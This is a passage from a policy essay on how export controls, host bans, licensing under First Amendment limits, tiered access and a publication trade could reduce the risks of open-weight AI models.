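Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place that many users must pass through and the law can reach. The obvious candidates are developers before publication, companies that distribute and host models, and suppliers of computing power.

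Before a model is published, a government can completely stop a developer in its own country from releasing it, but export law is an awkward tool for this. Just Security points out that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their customers are, and would do little about misuse at home. It prefers decisions model by model.

American export law has also moved away from controlling weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule of November 2026 dropped the Diffusion Rule's control on weights and turned to chips and data centres. Controls on chips and data centres may slow a rival state, but they do little against an amateur, who can buy access to a finished model from a company that hosts it.

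Even the chip rule may be legally vulnerable. WilmerHale reports that the Bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to its regulations, and had backed a bill that would give it authority over remote access. The June letters to Anthropic raised a similar doubt because, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), treating access to a model as an export was new.

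Uren thought in July that a Chinese developer would almost certainly be put on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may send to listed firms. A listing might slow the developer's next model, but it wouldn't by itself stop anyone from downloading one it has already released.

#### Hosts and download sites

MacCarthy wants to enforce bans on dangerous open models through hosts and cloud companies. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread worldwide within minutes, so "bad actors abroad would simply download them" while honest Americans lost access. He compares this to the argument that gun bans disarm only the law-abiding, and replies that a ban would push a model underground, where most people wouldn't look for it.

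Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also favours action by the companies that provide access to models, though it recommends that the government drop export controls that don't achieve their aims. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls the capability itself or only who can use it easily.

A host ban probably only makes a model harder to get, but sometimes that is enough. Suppose 100 amateurs would misuse a model, and 80 of them would give up if they couldn't find it on a well-known site. The ban would prevent most of the harm from amateurs, even though anyone determined could still get a copy. It would do little against a group like GTG-1002, so Peng and MacCarthy are each right about a different attacker.

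*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. The first practical difficulty is identifying the model. A host can recognise an exact copy automatically, but changing a single weight produces a different file. Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face that derive from Qwen. To enforce a ban on Qwen's most capable version, Hugging Face would have to work out which of that version's descendants still had the dangerous ability. A ban is easier to manage if it covers a few models that failed a test, and if hosts must act when notified and check popular derivatives instead of inspecting every upload.

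The effect on sovereignty could be large. If Hugging Face removed a model on Washington's orders, users in Singapore would lose that source too. Governments alarmed when Anthropic switched off its models in June would have another reason to set up their own download sites, where US orders would not apply.

#### Beyond one country's law

Only Beijing can stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model, and American officials would have no say in that decision. Even under Beijing's new registration system, it is unclear what counts as exporting a model, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

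MacCarthy wants the United States and China to cooperate on narrow technical dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as they already do against some online crime. He thinks Washington would have more leverage if every model, foreign or American, had to pass US safety tests to enter the American market. The leverage may be modest, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing. But a developer that sells its own service to Americans, or hopes they will build on its models, would have something to lose. The United States would have little standing to ask China to test open models if it exempted them from its own tests.

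### The First Amendment

A rule that requires permission to publish weights might count as a restriction on speech under the American Constitution. The leading precedent comes from the 1990s, when the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, share an encryption program and a paper about it. According to Lawfare, a district court held that the paper and the program's source code, which is written in a language people can read, were both speech.

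Weights are different, because nobody writes them and nobody can read them. The article on SB 1047 therefore argues that they almost never express anyone's ideas, and that a state may regulate them for what they do. Courts would then probably ask whether the rule serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary. A rule meant to prevent mass casualties should pass that test easily. Another Lawfare article disagrees, arguing that language models are models of expression and have a clear claim to the strictest protection.

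In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is an open question whether the First Amendment covers model weights, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. That is sensible because the protections are a small burden compared with having a court strike down the whole rule. When officials license speech, American courts generally expect clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and they expect the government to justify any refusal.

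The last of these seems to conflict with the idea that, for the gravest harms, developers should have to show that publishing is safe. A rule can partly satisfy both. The developer must submit the model for testing and either pay for the test or accept a free one. If the government then refuses permission to publish, the government must show that the model crossed the published threshold. Inconclusive tests are harder to handle. The rule could briefly delay publication for more testing, but a court that treats weights as speech might not allow an indefinite delay.

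The rule should also exclude research papers, since a paper describing how to train a model is much more clearly speech than the weights are. It should not cover political content either, because a general ban on models for the opinions they produce would be much harder to defend than a ban on models that help people make viruses. The Manhattan Institute does list Chinese propaganda among the risks of Chinese models, and CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated more of it than American models did. An agency choosing a model for its own staff would probably have more freedom to take that into account.

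### Tiers and a trade

*Beyond the Binary* and the Manhattan Institute each propose a system for deciding when developers publish weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels propose making openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models would stay fully open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, after applying much as they do for health data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without holding the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

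Vetted downloads have a weakness that the comparison with health data obscures. A single leaked copy of the weights can make the model public for good. If each of n recipients has a probability q of leaking it, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 0.1%, that is about 5% for 50 recipients and 63% for 1,000. Vetted downloads therefore suit a small group of researchers who need the weights themselves. A sandbox is safer for everyone else. However, the developer has to pay for it and can withdraw it, so it loses some of what makes open models useful.

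The Manhattan Institute starts from the opposite problem, that American companies publish too little and too unpredictably. The leading laboratories don't open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. They also want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models. The institute proposes that any company claiming this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

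The trade addresses an origin harm, American dependence on Chinese models, by giving customers an alternative, while tiers address harms that openness increases. The two could work together. The evaluation would determine which tier a model belongs in, and the schedule would set when the developer must have one ready. The Institute admits that its target is narrow, because a release has to be good enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish and no threat to a company's intellectual property. A model about as capable as the best Chinese one would probably meet these conditions, and it would give China's army little it doesn't already have.

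A schedule also puts pressure on the evaluators, because a company that would lose its antitrust protection by missing a date will want its model to pass, as will the officials who favour the scheme. The law should let a failed evaluation postpone the release without penalty, and someone other than the company should choose the evaluator. The law should also specify the licence, because a company could otherwise meet its schedule with one so restrictive that few customers would switch. The Manhattan Institute found that 81% of Chinese models with more than 20 billion weights came with one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

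Neither proposal binds developers abroad, and the trade binds only American companies that want the protection. Özcan and colleagues look to the network of national AI safety institutes for common thresholds. Until those exist, a model judged too dangerous for the open tier in one country may still be available to download from another.
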